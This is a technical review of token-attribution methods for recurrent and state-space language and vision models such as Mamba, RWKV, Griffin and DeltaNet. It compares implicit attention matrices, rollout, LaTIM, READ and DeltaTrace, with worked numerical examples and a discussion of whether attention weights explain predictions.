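Wolf and colleagues tested what each factor adds by removing factors from the matrix while leaving the network unchanged. They used a small vision Mamba and ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of photographs with outlines of the main object. They computed a relevance map from each version of the matrix and compared it with the outline using mean intersection over union. This is the area that the map and the object share, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over object and background.

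| Version | Factors in the matrix | Mean intersection over union (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | WαZM | 62.51 |
| Without SiLU | WαM | 62.41 |
| Without gate | αZM | 55.78 |
| Without convolution | WαZ | 50.64 |
| Scan only | α | 53.19 |

Removing only the convolution lowers the score more than removing everything except the scan, so a matrix that covers more of the block isn't always a better explanation. Pixel accuracy and mean average precision, the other two measures in the test, show the same order. The benefit of each factor depends on which others are present. Adding the gate to a matrix that already has the convolution and SiLU raises the score by 6.73 points, whereas adding the gate and SiLU to the bare scan lowers it by 2.55.

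Part of the reason may be that a gate multiplies a whole row of a channel's matrix by one number, so it cannot change the relative weights of the tokens in that row. Its effect appears only when a method combines channels or layers, because the gate then changes how much each one counts. If the individual maps are poor without the convolution, emphasising some of them may not help. This is a guess, and Wolf and colleagues don't test an explanation.

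The convolution might improve the match with an object's outline simply by smoothing the matrix. Wolf and colleagues observe that it spreads weight to neighbouring positions, and neighbouring patches of a photograph usually belong to the same object, so almost any smoothing might help. Blurring the scan-only map with an arbitrary filter would have been a useful control, but they don't report one. An outline also shows only where the object is, which need not be what the classifier used. The only component test they report with perturbations is on film reviews, where including the gate in RWKV, another recurrent model, improved the results.

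Differences of about a point in the table may come from implementation. The same paper gives 54.24 for the earlier scan-only method of Ali and colleagues and 53.19 for "Only S6" in the ablation, though the two should be nearly the same. The SiLU's 0.10 difference is therefore negligible, but the losses from dropping the gate or convolution from the full matrix are much too large to explain this way.

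### Mamba-2, Griffin and RWKV

The Hyena paper had already combined convolutions and gates into one matrix to imitate attention, while Wolf and colleagues wanted to describe existing models. Many of these models have a linear recurrence, a short filter before it, and a gate on the output.

Mamba-2 adds a normalisation after the gate, which divides each position's values by their root mean square over a group of d channels. If $p_i[c]$ is the gated value of channel c at position i, the matrix gains one more diagonal factor:

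$$H = N W \alpha Z M, \qquad N_{ii} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{c} p_i[c]^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

A learned scale for each channel multiplies this factor. The divisor depends on every token and channel that fed into position i, but H includes it as another constant. The formula printed by Wolf and colleagues uses deviations from the mean, so it computes the standard deviation instead of the root mean square. For two channels with values 3 and 4, that would give a divisor of 0.5 instead of 3.54. The error would not change the order of tokens within a row, but it could badly distort the balance between heads.

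Griffin, a model from Google DeepMind, combines recurrent layers with attention over a local window. Its recurrent unit keeps a single number per channel, with an input-dependent decay $a_t$ and an input gate $e_t$, both between 0 and 1:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a_t^2}\; e_t x_t.$$

Unrolling this as before gives

$$H = W \tilde{\alpha} M, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} a_k\Big)\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\; e_j.$$

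There is no Z because no activation follows the convolution, and W holds a GeLU gate, which is similar to a SiLU. The square root gives new input more weight when a channel keeps less of its old state. For example, a channel that keeps 0.8 of its old state scales the new input by 0.6. Since there is no query, every entry of $\tilde{\alpha}$ is positive or zero, so negative weights in H can come only from the filter or the gate.

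RWKV is closer to softmax attention. It takes a weighted average of values, and the weights depend on each token's key $k_j$, a fixed decay w and a learned bonus b for the current token:

$$H = W\hat{\alpha}, \qquad \hat{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{1}{D_i}\begin{cases} e^{\,k_j-(i-1-j)w} & j<i,\\ e^{\,b+k_i} & j=i.\end{cases}$$

$D_i$ is the sum of the numerators in row i, and W holds a sigmoid gate. (Wolf and colleagues' printed version of $\hat{\alpha}$ has some indices mixed up, but the formula here follows from the recurrence they start from.) If three tokens have numerators of 2, 1 and 1 in the last row, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a gate of 0.8 turns these into 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. As in softmax attention, a token in between affects an earlier token's weight only through the denominator.

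RWKV's short filter is the token shift, which mixes each token with the one before it. Wolf and colleagues include it in the keys and the gate but ignore it for the values, which are the part that receives credit. This simplification seems risky because the convolution mattered so much in their ablation on Mamba. It is also easy to avoid, since a shift is a convolution with a filter of length two.

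The formula describes RWKV-4. RWKV-5 replaced the weighted average with a matrix-valued state, and RWKV-6 made the decay depend on the input, as shown in the comparison of architectures in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Wolf and colleagues also give matrices for RetNet and HGRN, two other gated recurrent models.

### Which factor is the weight?

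All these formulas treat the gate as a weight and take the values from the recurrence, but the product doesn't require this. In the example above, the third output is 0.5 × 1.56 = 0.78, where 0.5 comes from the gate and 1.56 from the scan. Holding the gate constant divides the 0.78 among the three tokens, and token 3 gets 0.16. One could equally hold the scan's output constant and treat the gate as the value. Token 3 would then get the entire 0.78, because the gate at position 3 depends directly only on that token. Splitting the product equally between its factors would give token 3 a share of 0.47. In all three versions, the tokens' shares add up to exactly 0.78.

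Exactness is a weak requirement because, for a given input, L outputs put only L constraints on the roughly L²/2 free entries of a causal matrix. If no input is zero, a diagonal matrix with entries $y_i/u_i$ also satisfies y = Hu, but it credits each output entirely to the token at its own position. The case for the full-block matrix is that its factors follow the network's operations, though this still leaves a choice wherever two input-dependent numbers are multiplied.

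The gate can arguably be treated as a weight, because it moves no information between positions. Peng and colleagues similarly describe RWKV-7's gates as controlling how much information passes, while other vectors carry it. However, *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives parameters with which a gated linear recurrent network uses elementwise products to compute linear self-attention, and finds that trained networks can learn this solution. In such a network, a multiplicative branch can carry part of the content, so calling it only a weight would be misleading.

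*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit between a gate and the value it multiplies. The method compares two runs of a model, one on the original prompt and one in which end-of-sequence tokens replace the tokens to be explained. When both factors of a product change, it multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average across the two runs. Suppose a gate goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and the value it multiplies goes from 0.4 to 1.6. The product rises by 0.72, from 0.08 to 0.80. The gate's share is 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30 and the value's share is 1.2 × 0.35 = 0.42. This split is reasonable but still a convention, and the result now depends on the reference input.

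The SiLU after the convolution raises a similar problem. At position 2 in the example, tokens 1 and 2 contribute +1 and −1 to the convolution. Wolf and colleagues multiply both contributions by 0.5, the sigmoid of their sum, and get +0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct output of zero. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, instead apply the SiLU to each contribution separately, which gives +0.73 and −0.27. These add up to 0.46, so this decomposition is only approximate. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, they measured an average error per layer of 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third.

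To eliminate the error, Pitorro and Treviso removed the activation and continued training the model. This made the decomposition exact and hardly changed translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on COMET, an automatic measure). Using the sigmoid as a coefficient is also exact, apart from the bias, and needs no retraining, but it gives a token no credit for changing the sigmoid that scales its neighbours.

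### Delta-rule models

In the recurrences so far, the state can only fade, coordinate by coordinate. Peng and colleagues call decay "a blunt tool" because it cannot remove only what the state holds under a particular key. DeltaNet can do this. The state of one head is a matrix $S_t$ that stores values under keys. At each step, the layer reads the value that the state currently returns for the new key $k_t$, and writes only the difference from the new value $v_t$:

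$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top = S_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the new one replaces. The transition $I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ is generally a full matrix, so the order of the factors now matters. Unrolling still works. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, the result is an attention matrix with one number for each pair of tokens:

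$$\alpha_{ij} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top (I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_i k_i k_i^\top)\, q_i.$$

The printed entry lacks the factor $\beta_j$, although the unrolled recurrence just before it includes it. Computing the whole matrix involves a matrix inverse, which naively takes time cubic in the sequence length. Computing a single row takes much less time, because one can start from the query and apply the transitions one at a time.

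If three tokens have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), every β is 1, and the last query is (1, 0), then the third weight is the query's dot product with the third key, 0.6. The third transition changes the query to (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Its dot product with the second key gives the second weight, −0.48. The second transition changes the query to (0.64, 0), so the first weight is 0.64.

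| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without the delta rule | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weight with the delta rule | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.6 |

Token 2's key is at right angles to the query, so without the delta rule it would have no influence on this output. Token 2 gets a negative weight because token 3 overwrites the value the state returns for token 3's key, which overlaps with both earlier keys. A single decay factor like Mamba-2's could only have shrunk the first two weights together, leaving the second at zero. If the values are 5, 3 and 7, the output is 3.2 − 1.44 + 4.2 = 5.96, which matches the recurrence.

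The attribution again depends on what counts as a value. Yang and colleagues also express DeltaNet as ordinary linear attention over "pseudo" values, the differences that the layer actually writes. In the example, these are 5, 3 and 1.6. With the weights in the first row of the table, they give 5 + 0 + 0.96 = 5.96, the same total as before. The third token now contributes 0.96 instead of 4.2. Both calculations are correct, but the original values are better for token attribution because the pseudo-value of token 3 already contains a correction for tokens 1 and 2.

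Gated DeltaNet adds a decay. According to *STEPQuant* (2026), it uses one factor per head, while the related Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each key channel. A single factor multiplies $\alpha_{ij}$ by the product of the decays after token j, as in Mamba-2, but separate factors have to stay inside the chain of transitions. The general recurrence in *ReWY* (2026) also allows a different write strength for each value channel, in which case the channels of a head no longer share exactly the same matrix.

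RWKV-7 has both a decay for each channel and a more flexible delta rule, in which the key for removal can differ from the key for writing. Peng and colleagues give the unrolled state, and multiplying it by the query (which they call the receptance) gives the weights. The rest of the block needs more care than in Mamba:

- The normalisation does subtract the mean over the head's channels. Because those channels share their weights, one can account for this by subtracting from each token's value vector its own mean.
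- A bonus for the current token comes after the normalisation, so it forms a separate diagonal term.
- Beyond the first layer, the values are a blend of the current layer's values and the first layer's. A matrix applied only to the current layer's input misses this direct path from the first layer.

*Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) reports that the convolution produces the queries, keys and values in the large Qwen3.5 models, which use Gated DeltaNet. The convolution therefore affects both what a layer writes and what it reads. A full-block matrix modelled on that of Wolf and colleagues would include the convolution of the values as M and treat the convolutions of the queries and keys as part of the coefficients. Yang and colleagues suggest that the DeltaNet matrix could be useful for interpretability, and Pitorro and Treviso say that their method could extend to DeltaNet, but neither group tests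 its suggestion.

### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

Many recent models use both recurrent and attention layers. According to *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), 48 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.6-27B are gated delta layers, and every fourth layer uses standard attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jamba also alternates the two types, while Falcon-H1 runs attention and a state-space layer side by side.

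In principle, hybrids fit the framework easily. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) writes both Mamba and attention layers as a matrix times the input. When the layers alternate, one can follow a token through each matrix in turn. When they run in parallel, one can add the token's contributions from both. But softmax weights and recurrent weights aren't on the same scale, so one has to multiply them by their values and output projections before comparing them.

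Published plots of implicit attention often leave out the convolution and gate. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), for example, plots only the scan's implicit attention for a Mamba model with 1 billion parameters, beside the attention of a Llama model of the same size. The Mamba weights cluster near the diagonal, whereas the weights in the transformer's early layers are spread almost evenly. The plots use absolute values divided by the largest value in each row, so they don't show the signs or the overall strength of a row.

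Afendulev and colleagues provide good evidence that explaining a hybrid model requires looking beyond its attention layers, even though attention weights are easy to get. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, then kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state before asking a question. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items from the context. With only the recurrent state, they got none right. The pattern reversed for an instruction to answer in a certain language. The recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of the full model's accuracy, while the attention cache alone left about 1%.

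Erasing half of a model's memory is an unnatural intervention, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first context and was in the language requested by the second. An attribution based on attention layers alone could therefore include the source of a fact but miss the words that determined the answer's language.

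Recurrent matrices would only partly fill this gap. *HydraHead* (2026) warns that an attention pattern shows what a head computes but not whether the model depends on it, since later layers may override the result. This limitation also applies to implicit attention.

Liang and colleagues' method, DeltaTrace, covers both types of layer without building any matrices. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and its scores add up to the difference in the response's log-probability between the original and masked prompts. They tested it on Qwen3.5-9B against FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method. In a perturbation test that replaced the highest-ranked tokens first, DeltaTrace did better on 9 of 13 tasks. It did worse on three tasks that ask for several items at once and, very slightly, on one that involves tracing long chains of variables.

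This test may favour DeltaTrace, because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that the method uses as its reference. The other main test avoids this problem by checking whether the highest-ranked text includes known evidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts in 95.8% of the 48 examples, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace.

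## How are the matrices turned into token scores?

A Mamba-1 language model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers, and the scan in each layer runs over 2,048 channels. A single prompt therefore produces nearly 100,000 implicit attention matrices, but a token attribution needs only one number per token. Reducing the matrices to these scores requires choosing a row of each matrix and a way to combine the channels and layers.

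The choice of row follows from where the model makes its prediction. In a language model, this is the last token. In an image classifier, it is usually the class token, an extra token that represents no image patch and whose final vector is used to classify the image. Vision Mamba scans the image in both directions, so Ali and colleagues add the two directions' matrices before reading the class token's row. They then arrange the scores in the grid of patches and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

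### Raw attention and rollout

The simplest recipe, raw attention, averages the chosen row over all channels and layers. If $E^{\lambda}$ is the average of the matrices of all channels in layer λ, and i is the position that makes the prediction, token j gets the score

$$R_j = \frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{\Lambda} E^{\lambda}_{ij},$$

where Λ is the number of layers. Ali and colleagues found that averaging over all the layers worked best for this recipe.

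Raw attention treats position j as if it held only token j in every layer. After the first layer this is no longer true, since each position has received information from the positions before it. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for transformers, follows these indirect routes by multiplying the matrices of successive layers:

$$\rho = (I+E^{\Lambda})\cdots(I+E^{2})(I+E^{1}).$$

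The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. The matrices of later layers go on the left because they act on the output of earlier layers.

Take two layers and three tokens, with the averaged matrices

$$
E^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad
E^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.
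$$

The prediction comes from position 3. The last row of $I+E^{2}$ is (0.1, 0.8, 1.5), and multiplying it by $I+E^{1}$ gives the rollout scores:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rollout | 1.25 | 1.35 | 2.25 |

Token 1's score is a third of token 2's under raw attention and almost equal to it under rollout. Most of the difference comes from the route through position 2. The first layer copies token 1 into position 2 with a weight of 1, and the second layer reads position 2 with a weight of 0.8, which adds 0.8 to token 1's score. The routes through positions 1 and 3 add 0.15 and 0.30.

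Adding the identity causes a problem here that it doesn't cause with softmax attention. A softmax row sums to one, so adding the identity gives the skip connection the same total weight as the attention layer. This is a crude assumption, but it is the same in every layer. The rows of the scan have no fixed sum. One could divide all the readout vectors $C_t$ in a Mamba-1 layer by ten, along with the learned multiple of the current input, and multiply the block's last linear layer by ten. The network would compute the same function, but the layer's scan-only matrices would be ten times smaller. If this were done in both layers of the example, the rollout scores would be about 0.04, 0.09 and 1.10, and token 1 would have less than half of token 2's score. Rollout of scan-only matrices therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

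Neither raw attention nor rollout depends on the class being explained. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, each method gives the same map for both classes.

### Mamba-Attribution

To get a map for a particular class, Ali and colleagues adapted a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf had designed for transformers. The original multiplies each head's gradients by relevance scores from LRP, averages the products over heads, and sets negative results to zero. Mamba-Attribution replaces the relevance scores with the implicit attention matrices, because these gave better maps in practice. It also takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the block's output, which comes after the gate, so that the gate has some influence on the result. If $G^{\lambda}$ is this gradient averaged over channels, the matrix for layer λ is

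$$\beta^{\lambda} = I + \big(G^{\lambda} \odot E^{\lambda}\big)^{+},$$

where the plus sign means that only positive entries remain. The matrices of successive layers are then multiplied together as in rollout.

The formula is ambiguous because, after averaging over channels, the gradient has one number per position, whereas $E^{\lambda}$ has one per pair of positions. The natural reading is to multiply each row of the matrix, which belongs to one output position, by the gradient at that position. For example, if the class token's row is (0.8, −0.4, 0.5), the positive part of the product is (0.4, 0, 0.25) with an average gradient of 0.5 and (0, 0.2, 0) with an average gradient of −0.5. On this reading, the sign of a single average determines which tokens can get a positive value from that row.

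The order of averaging and multiplying also affects the scores. Suppose two channels have gradients of 1 and −1, and weights of 0.6 and −0.6 for some token. Both products are 0.6, so both channels support the class. The method for transformers averages these products and would give the token a score of 0.6. Mamba-Attribution averages the gradients and the weights separately before multiplying, and since both averages are zero, the token's score is zero. One reason for the change may be that the block's last linear layer mixes the channels, so the output channels no longer correspond to those of the scan.

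### What averaging and clipping discard

All three recipes average over channels before accounting for what the channels contain. A token with weights of 0.8 in one channel and −0.6 in another has an average weight of only 0.1, but if its inputs to those channels are 1 and −1, it contributes +0.8 and +0.6. The average also treats every channel as equally important, even though the next linear layer may give one channel a large weight and another a weight near zero.

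Ali and colleagues compared averaging the weights across channels with other simple rules for rollout on ImageNet-Segmentation. Averaging gave a mean intersection over union of 51.5%, compared with 48.7% for taking the largest weight and 34.7% for taking the smallest. Multiplying the weights together gave a similar 50.5% and better pixel accuracy than averaging, but clearly worse mean average precision. Averaging is therefore a reasonable choice among simple rules, but none of these rules uses the token's own values.

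Clipping removes evidence against the class. If a review calls a film "brilliant but far too long", an explanation of a positive verdict cannot show that "far too long" counted against it. Clipping can also remove evidence for the class by mistake, because the sign of a contribution depends on the signs of the gradient, the weight and the input, and Mamba-Attribution uses only the gradient and the weight.

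Even so, clipping helped in the tests. Without it, Mamba-Attribution's intersection over union on segmentation fell from 54.2% to 48.7%, and using absolute values instead gave 48.2%. Clipping also did better in a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. The segmentation result is weak evidence about faithfulness, because an object's outline doesn't show what counted against the class. A method that discards negative evidence therefore has an advantage in segmentation even if the classifier relied on that evidence.

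### The dispute over attention as explanation

An argument about transformers' predecessors also applies to these recipes. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks in which a recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and a single softmax attention layer then averages the encoder's states. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

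The first test compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and measures how the output changes. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ for attention was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

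The second test replaced the attention weights of a trained network and left everything else unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. They argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either would be misleading.

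Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but not the second. The components that compute the attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network, so inserting different weights by hand for each review doesn't show that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that attention may provide one explanation among several. A review of 179 words has 179 attention weights that are combined into a single score, so it is to be expected that many combinations give the same result.

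They also ran their own tests. On some of the datasets, networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal did almost as well as networks that learned them (0.960 against 0.964 on news articles, for instance). Such datasets aren't very useful for studying attention, because the network doesn't need it. For the others, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On IMDB this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from an adversary, a network trained to predict the same labels with attention as different as possible. The learned weights apparently contained useful information about which words mattered, at least on that task.

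Jain and Wallace's result on agreement with other measures seems the most relevant to a matrix without softmax, but it needs to be applied with care because they computed their gradients with the attention weights held fixed. If we hold the selection coefficients fixed in the same way, the derivative of a scan's output $y_i$ with respect to its input $x_j$ is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$, so the weights and gradients within one channel agree by construction. They can differ once we combine channels, pass through several layers, or multiply by the inputs. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that mixing between positions causes much of the disagreement. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, τ between attention weights and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to 0.65. In every Mamba layer after the first, the positions have already been mixed.

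The argument from alternative weights is weaker for Mamba because a scan could produce few of the alternatives. In a channel with one state coordinate, the weights of two tokens keep the same ratio in every later row, so shuffling a single row generally gives a matrix that no choice of selection coefficients could generate. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to inserting weights by hand is therefore stronger here, although it is even easier to find different weights that give the same output, because they don't have to be positive or sum to one.

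Their test with equal weights has no exact counterpart in Mamba, since the scan's rows have no fixed sum to divide equally, but using constant coefficients comes closest. Gu and Dao's results on Selective Copying show that input-dependent weights can matter a great deal, but not that they matter for a given sentiment classifier. If a layer contributes little to the model's performance, its weights would be as uninformative in Mamba as in the 2019 networks.

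### From weights to contributions

One response to the dispute is to stop asking what weights mean and calculate what each token adds to the output. Pitorro and Treviso do this in LaTIM, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL in 2025. For each pair of positions they compute a vector $T_i(x_j)$, the part of a block's output at position i that comes from its input at position j:

$$T_i(x_j) = W_{\text{out}}\,(z_i \odot v_{i\leftarrow j}), \qquad y_i = \sum_{j\le i} T_i(x_j).$$

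Here $v_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part of the scan's output that comes from token j, including the copies that the convolution spreads to later positions. The vector $z_i$ holds the gate's multipliers, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the block's last linear layer. For Mamba-2, the formula includes the normalisation after the gate as another fixed multiplier. Because the formula includes $W_{\text{out}}$, the arbitrary rescaling that changes rollout does not change the formula's output vectors.

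The sum is only approximate in an ordinary Mamba model because of how LaTIM splits the SiLU among tokens. Pitorro and Treviso also tried replacing the SiLU with Taylor expansions, which are easier to split among tokens, but the errors were larger.

A vector is still not a score. LaTIM has three ways of turning one into the other:

- The ℓ2 version takes the vector's length.
- The ALTI version, after a method for transformers by Ferrando and colleagues, measures how much closer the contribution brings us to the full output. It computes $\lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1$, sets negative values to zero, and divides by the total over all tokens. (The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values.)
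- The ALTI-Logit version multiplies the vector by the output embedding of the predicted token, which gives its direct effect on that token's logit.

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the output is (2, 2). Let the predicted token's output embedding be (1, 0.5).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | (3, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
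| ℓ2 | 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| ALTI | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Effect on the logit | +3.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

Tokens 2 and 3 have equal lengths, but ALTI scores token 2 zero because it points away from the output. Only the last row shows that token 2 lowered the logit, and only that row has a meaningful sum, which is the total of 3 that the block adds to the logit.

The ℓ2 and ALTI versions produce a separate map for every layer. ALTI-Logit combines the layers by calculating how much each position adds directly to the logit in each layer, then tracing those amounts back to the original tokens with a product of ALTI matrices. This product is much like rollout, but with rows that sum to one. The ALTI matrices have no negative entries, so the tracing can lose the sign of an indirect effect, although the direct effects keep theirs.

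Pitorro and Treviso tested the method on tasks where it is roughly known which tokens should matter. They trained small models of 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. Each copied token should depend on its original, so a good map should show a diagonal line. With the ℓ2 version, the average precision against this pattern was 0.86 for Mamba-2 and 0.41 for Mamba-1. The models had learned a pattern slightly off the diagonal, so the reference matrix covers three neighbouring diagonals instead of one. This is sensible, but it means the reference is partly based on what the maps had already shown.

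They also fine-tuned models of 130 and 370 million parameters to translate German and French into English, and compared the maps with word alignments. On German sentences aligned by people, the ℓ2 version had an error rate of 0.44 to 0.52, depending on the model, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for ALTI-Logit. However, the ℓ2 figures come from the best layer, whereas ALTI-Logit produces one map for the whole model. Without reference alignments, a user wouldn't know which layer to choose. Word alignment also measures whether an explanation looks right to a translator, and a model could translate "wäre" correctly by relying on some other word.

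Retrieval is closer to how people use language models. Pitorro and Treviso hid several named numbers in a long text and asked pretrained Mamba-2 models for one of them. In one example, the 370-million-parameter model returned one of the other numbers. The ℓ2 map highlighted both that number and the correct one, so information about the correct number had reached the later positions. The paper doesn't measure how often the maps help to diagnose an error.

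### Following the state at the classifier's position

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) also calculate contributions, but only for the one position the classifier reads. They developed the method for VideoMamba, a video classifier that cuts each frame into 196 patches. A clip of 16 frames has 3,137 tokens, including the class token. Each block scans the tokens in both directions. The class token comes first in the forward scan, where it can't receive information from any of the patches, and last in the backward scan, where it can receive information from all of them. READ therefore uses the backward scan.

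Unrolling that scan as before splits the state at its last position, L, into one part for each position s, and the split is exact for the given selection coefficients. Multiplying each part by $C_L$ gives the contribution of position s to the channel's output, which is the last row of the scan-only matrix times the inputs. READ's new steps are to pass these contributions through the gate and the block's last linear layer, then multiply the resulting vector by a readout direction to get a single number for the class. The token's score is the sum of these numbers over all blocks.

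The model normalises the class token's vector just before the classifier, so the logit depends only on the vector's direction, not its length. The classifier's weight vector for the class, though an obvious choice for the readout direction, can therefore misstate a block's effect on the logit. Suppose the class token's vector is (3, 4), a block adds another (3, 4), and the class has the weight vector (1, 0). The normalised vector is the same before and after, so the block hasn't changed the logit, but using the classifier's weights would credit the block with half of it, 0.42 out of 0.85.

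The gradient of the logit avoids this mistake because it ignores changes in length. But a gradient is only accurate for small changes, and the changes here are not small. The median block moves the class token's vector by 24% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient along the straight line from the vector before the block, $r^{\ell-1}$, to the vector after it:

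$$g^{\ell} = \int_0^1 \nabla S\big(r^{\ell-1} + u\,m^{\ell}\big)\,du,$$

where S is the logit as a function of the class token's vector and $m^{\ell}$ is what block ℓ adds. This is the same idea as Integrated Gradients, with the vector before the block as the reference input. It is much cheaper here, because the path runs only through the final normalisation and classifier and doesn't require running the model again. The blocks' total contributions add up to the change in the logit between the initial class token and the final one, with a median relative error below one in a million. With a single gradient taken at the end, the corresponding sum recovers only 24–35% of the value that the classifier's weights give.

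### The convolution and the limits of exactness

The scan's inputs come from a convolution that covers four positions, so the contribution of position s belongs partly to its neighbours. READ divides each position's credit according to the absolute values of the filter's weights. In the first block of the small VideoMamba, about 63% of the credit stays at its own position, but the average over the 24 blocks is only 32%, and slightly more than that goes to the neighbouring patch. READ never moves credit across the boundary between two frames, because the neighbouring tokens there show unrelated parts of the picture.

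This correction gave better scores than shifting the map by one patch on all three video datasets. Some control experiments support the explanation that credit was in the wrong place. Spreading the credit more widely made the results worse, so smoothing alone doesn't explain the gain. But on one dataset, assigning the filters to the wrong channels worked just as well, which suggests that the general shape of the filters matters more than their details.

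The correction is less exact than the full-block matrix of Wolf and colleagues. In the earlier example, where two tokens' contributions cancelled in the convolution, READ would start from a contribution of zero at that position and have nothing to divide. When Trędowicz and colleagues kept the signs of the filter weights, which might seem more faithful, the results were worse than for a random map. A possible reason is that the sign of a contribution depends on the product of the filter weight and the token's value, so the sign of the weight alone is misleading.

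Trędowicz and colleagues make a larger approximation by treating the blocks after the current one as an identity, so whatever a block adds to the class token's vector counts as if it went straight to the final normalisation. They also credit what a block reads from position p to patch p, even though earlier blocks have already mixed other patches into that position. In the two-layer rollout example, the second layer reads position 2 with a weight of 0.8, and much of the content there came from token 1. READ would credit all of that content to token 2. ALTI-Logit makes the same assumption about the direct path to the output, but it is designed to trace the contents of each position back to earlier tokens.

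To produce the finished map, READ also keeps only the 96 channels with the largest weights in each block and reduces the scores of patches on which blocks or channels disagree. To rank whole frames, it divides each frame's score by the square root of how much could have reached the class token from that frame regardless of its content. These steps help on some datasets and hurt on others. Only the decomposition of the state within one block is therefore exact, not the map that a user sees. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge the approximation across blocks and tested the method only on VideoMamba. It could probably be adapted to language models, which also read their prediction from one position after a final normalisation, but nobody has shown that this works.

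### What an explanation costs

READ needs one forward pass and no backward pass, whereas MambaLRP propagates relevance backwards. Trędowicz and colleagues measured the additional time and memory for one video clip, using the largest VideoMamba and a single RTX 4090 graphics card. An ordinary prediction takes 37 milliseconds and 0.51 GB of memory.

| Method | Extra time (ms) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
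| READ | 125 | 3.47 |
| READ, one block at a time | 172 | 0.06 |
| MambaLRP, released code | 19,807 | 6.08 |
| MambaLRP, faster code | 143 | 7.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 2,017 | 5.47 |

READ is about 160 times faster than the released code for MambaLRP, almost entirely because that code uses a slow loop over positions. Trędowicz and colleagues rewrote the code to use the same optimised scan as the model, which is possible because the scan is linear once the selection coefficients are fixed. The rewritten version gives practically identical scores and takes 143 milliseconds, so READ's speed advantage over it is small.

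READ needs only 0.06 GB of memory when it processes one block at a time, less than a hundredth of what MambaLRP uses, though it is then slightly slower than MambaLRP. A backward pass normally keeps each block's activations until it reaches that block. One could instead discard the activations and recompute them when needed, a standard way to save memory during training, but the comparison doesn't include this option.

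Storing implicit attention matrices takes far more memory. For a 16-frame clip and the small VideoMamba, Trędowicz and colleagues calculate that the matrices take 56 GB for one block and 1.3 TB for the whole model. Doubling the number of frames quadruples the total to 5.3 TB. For this reason, they left Mamba-Attribution out of their comparison.

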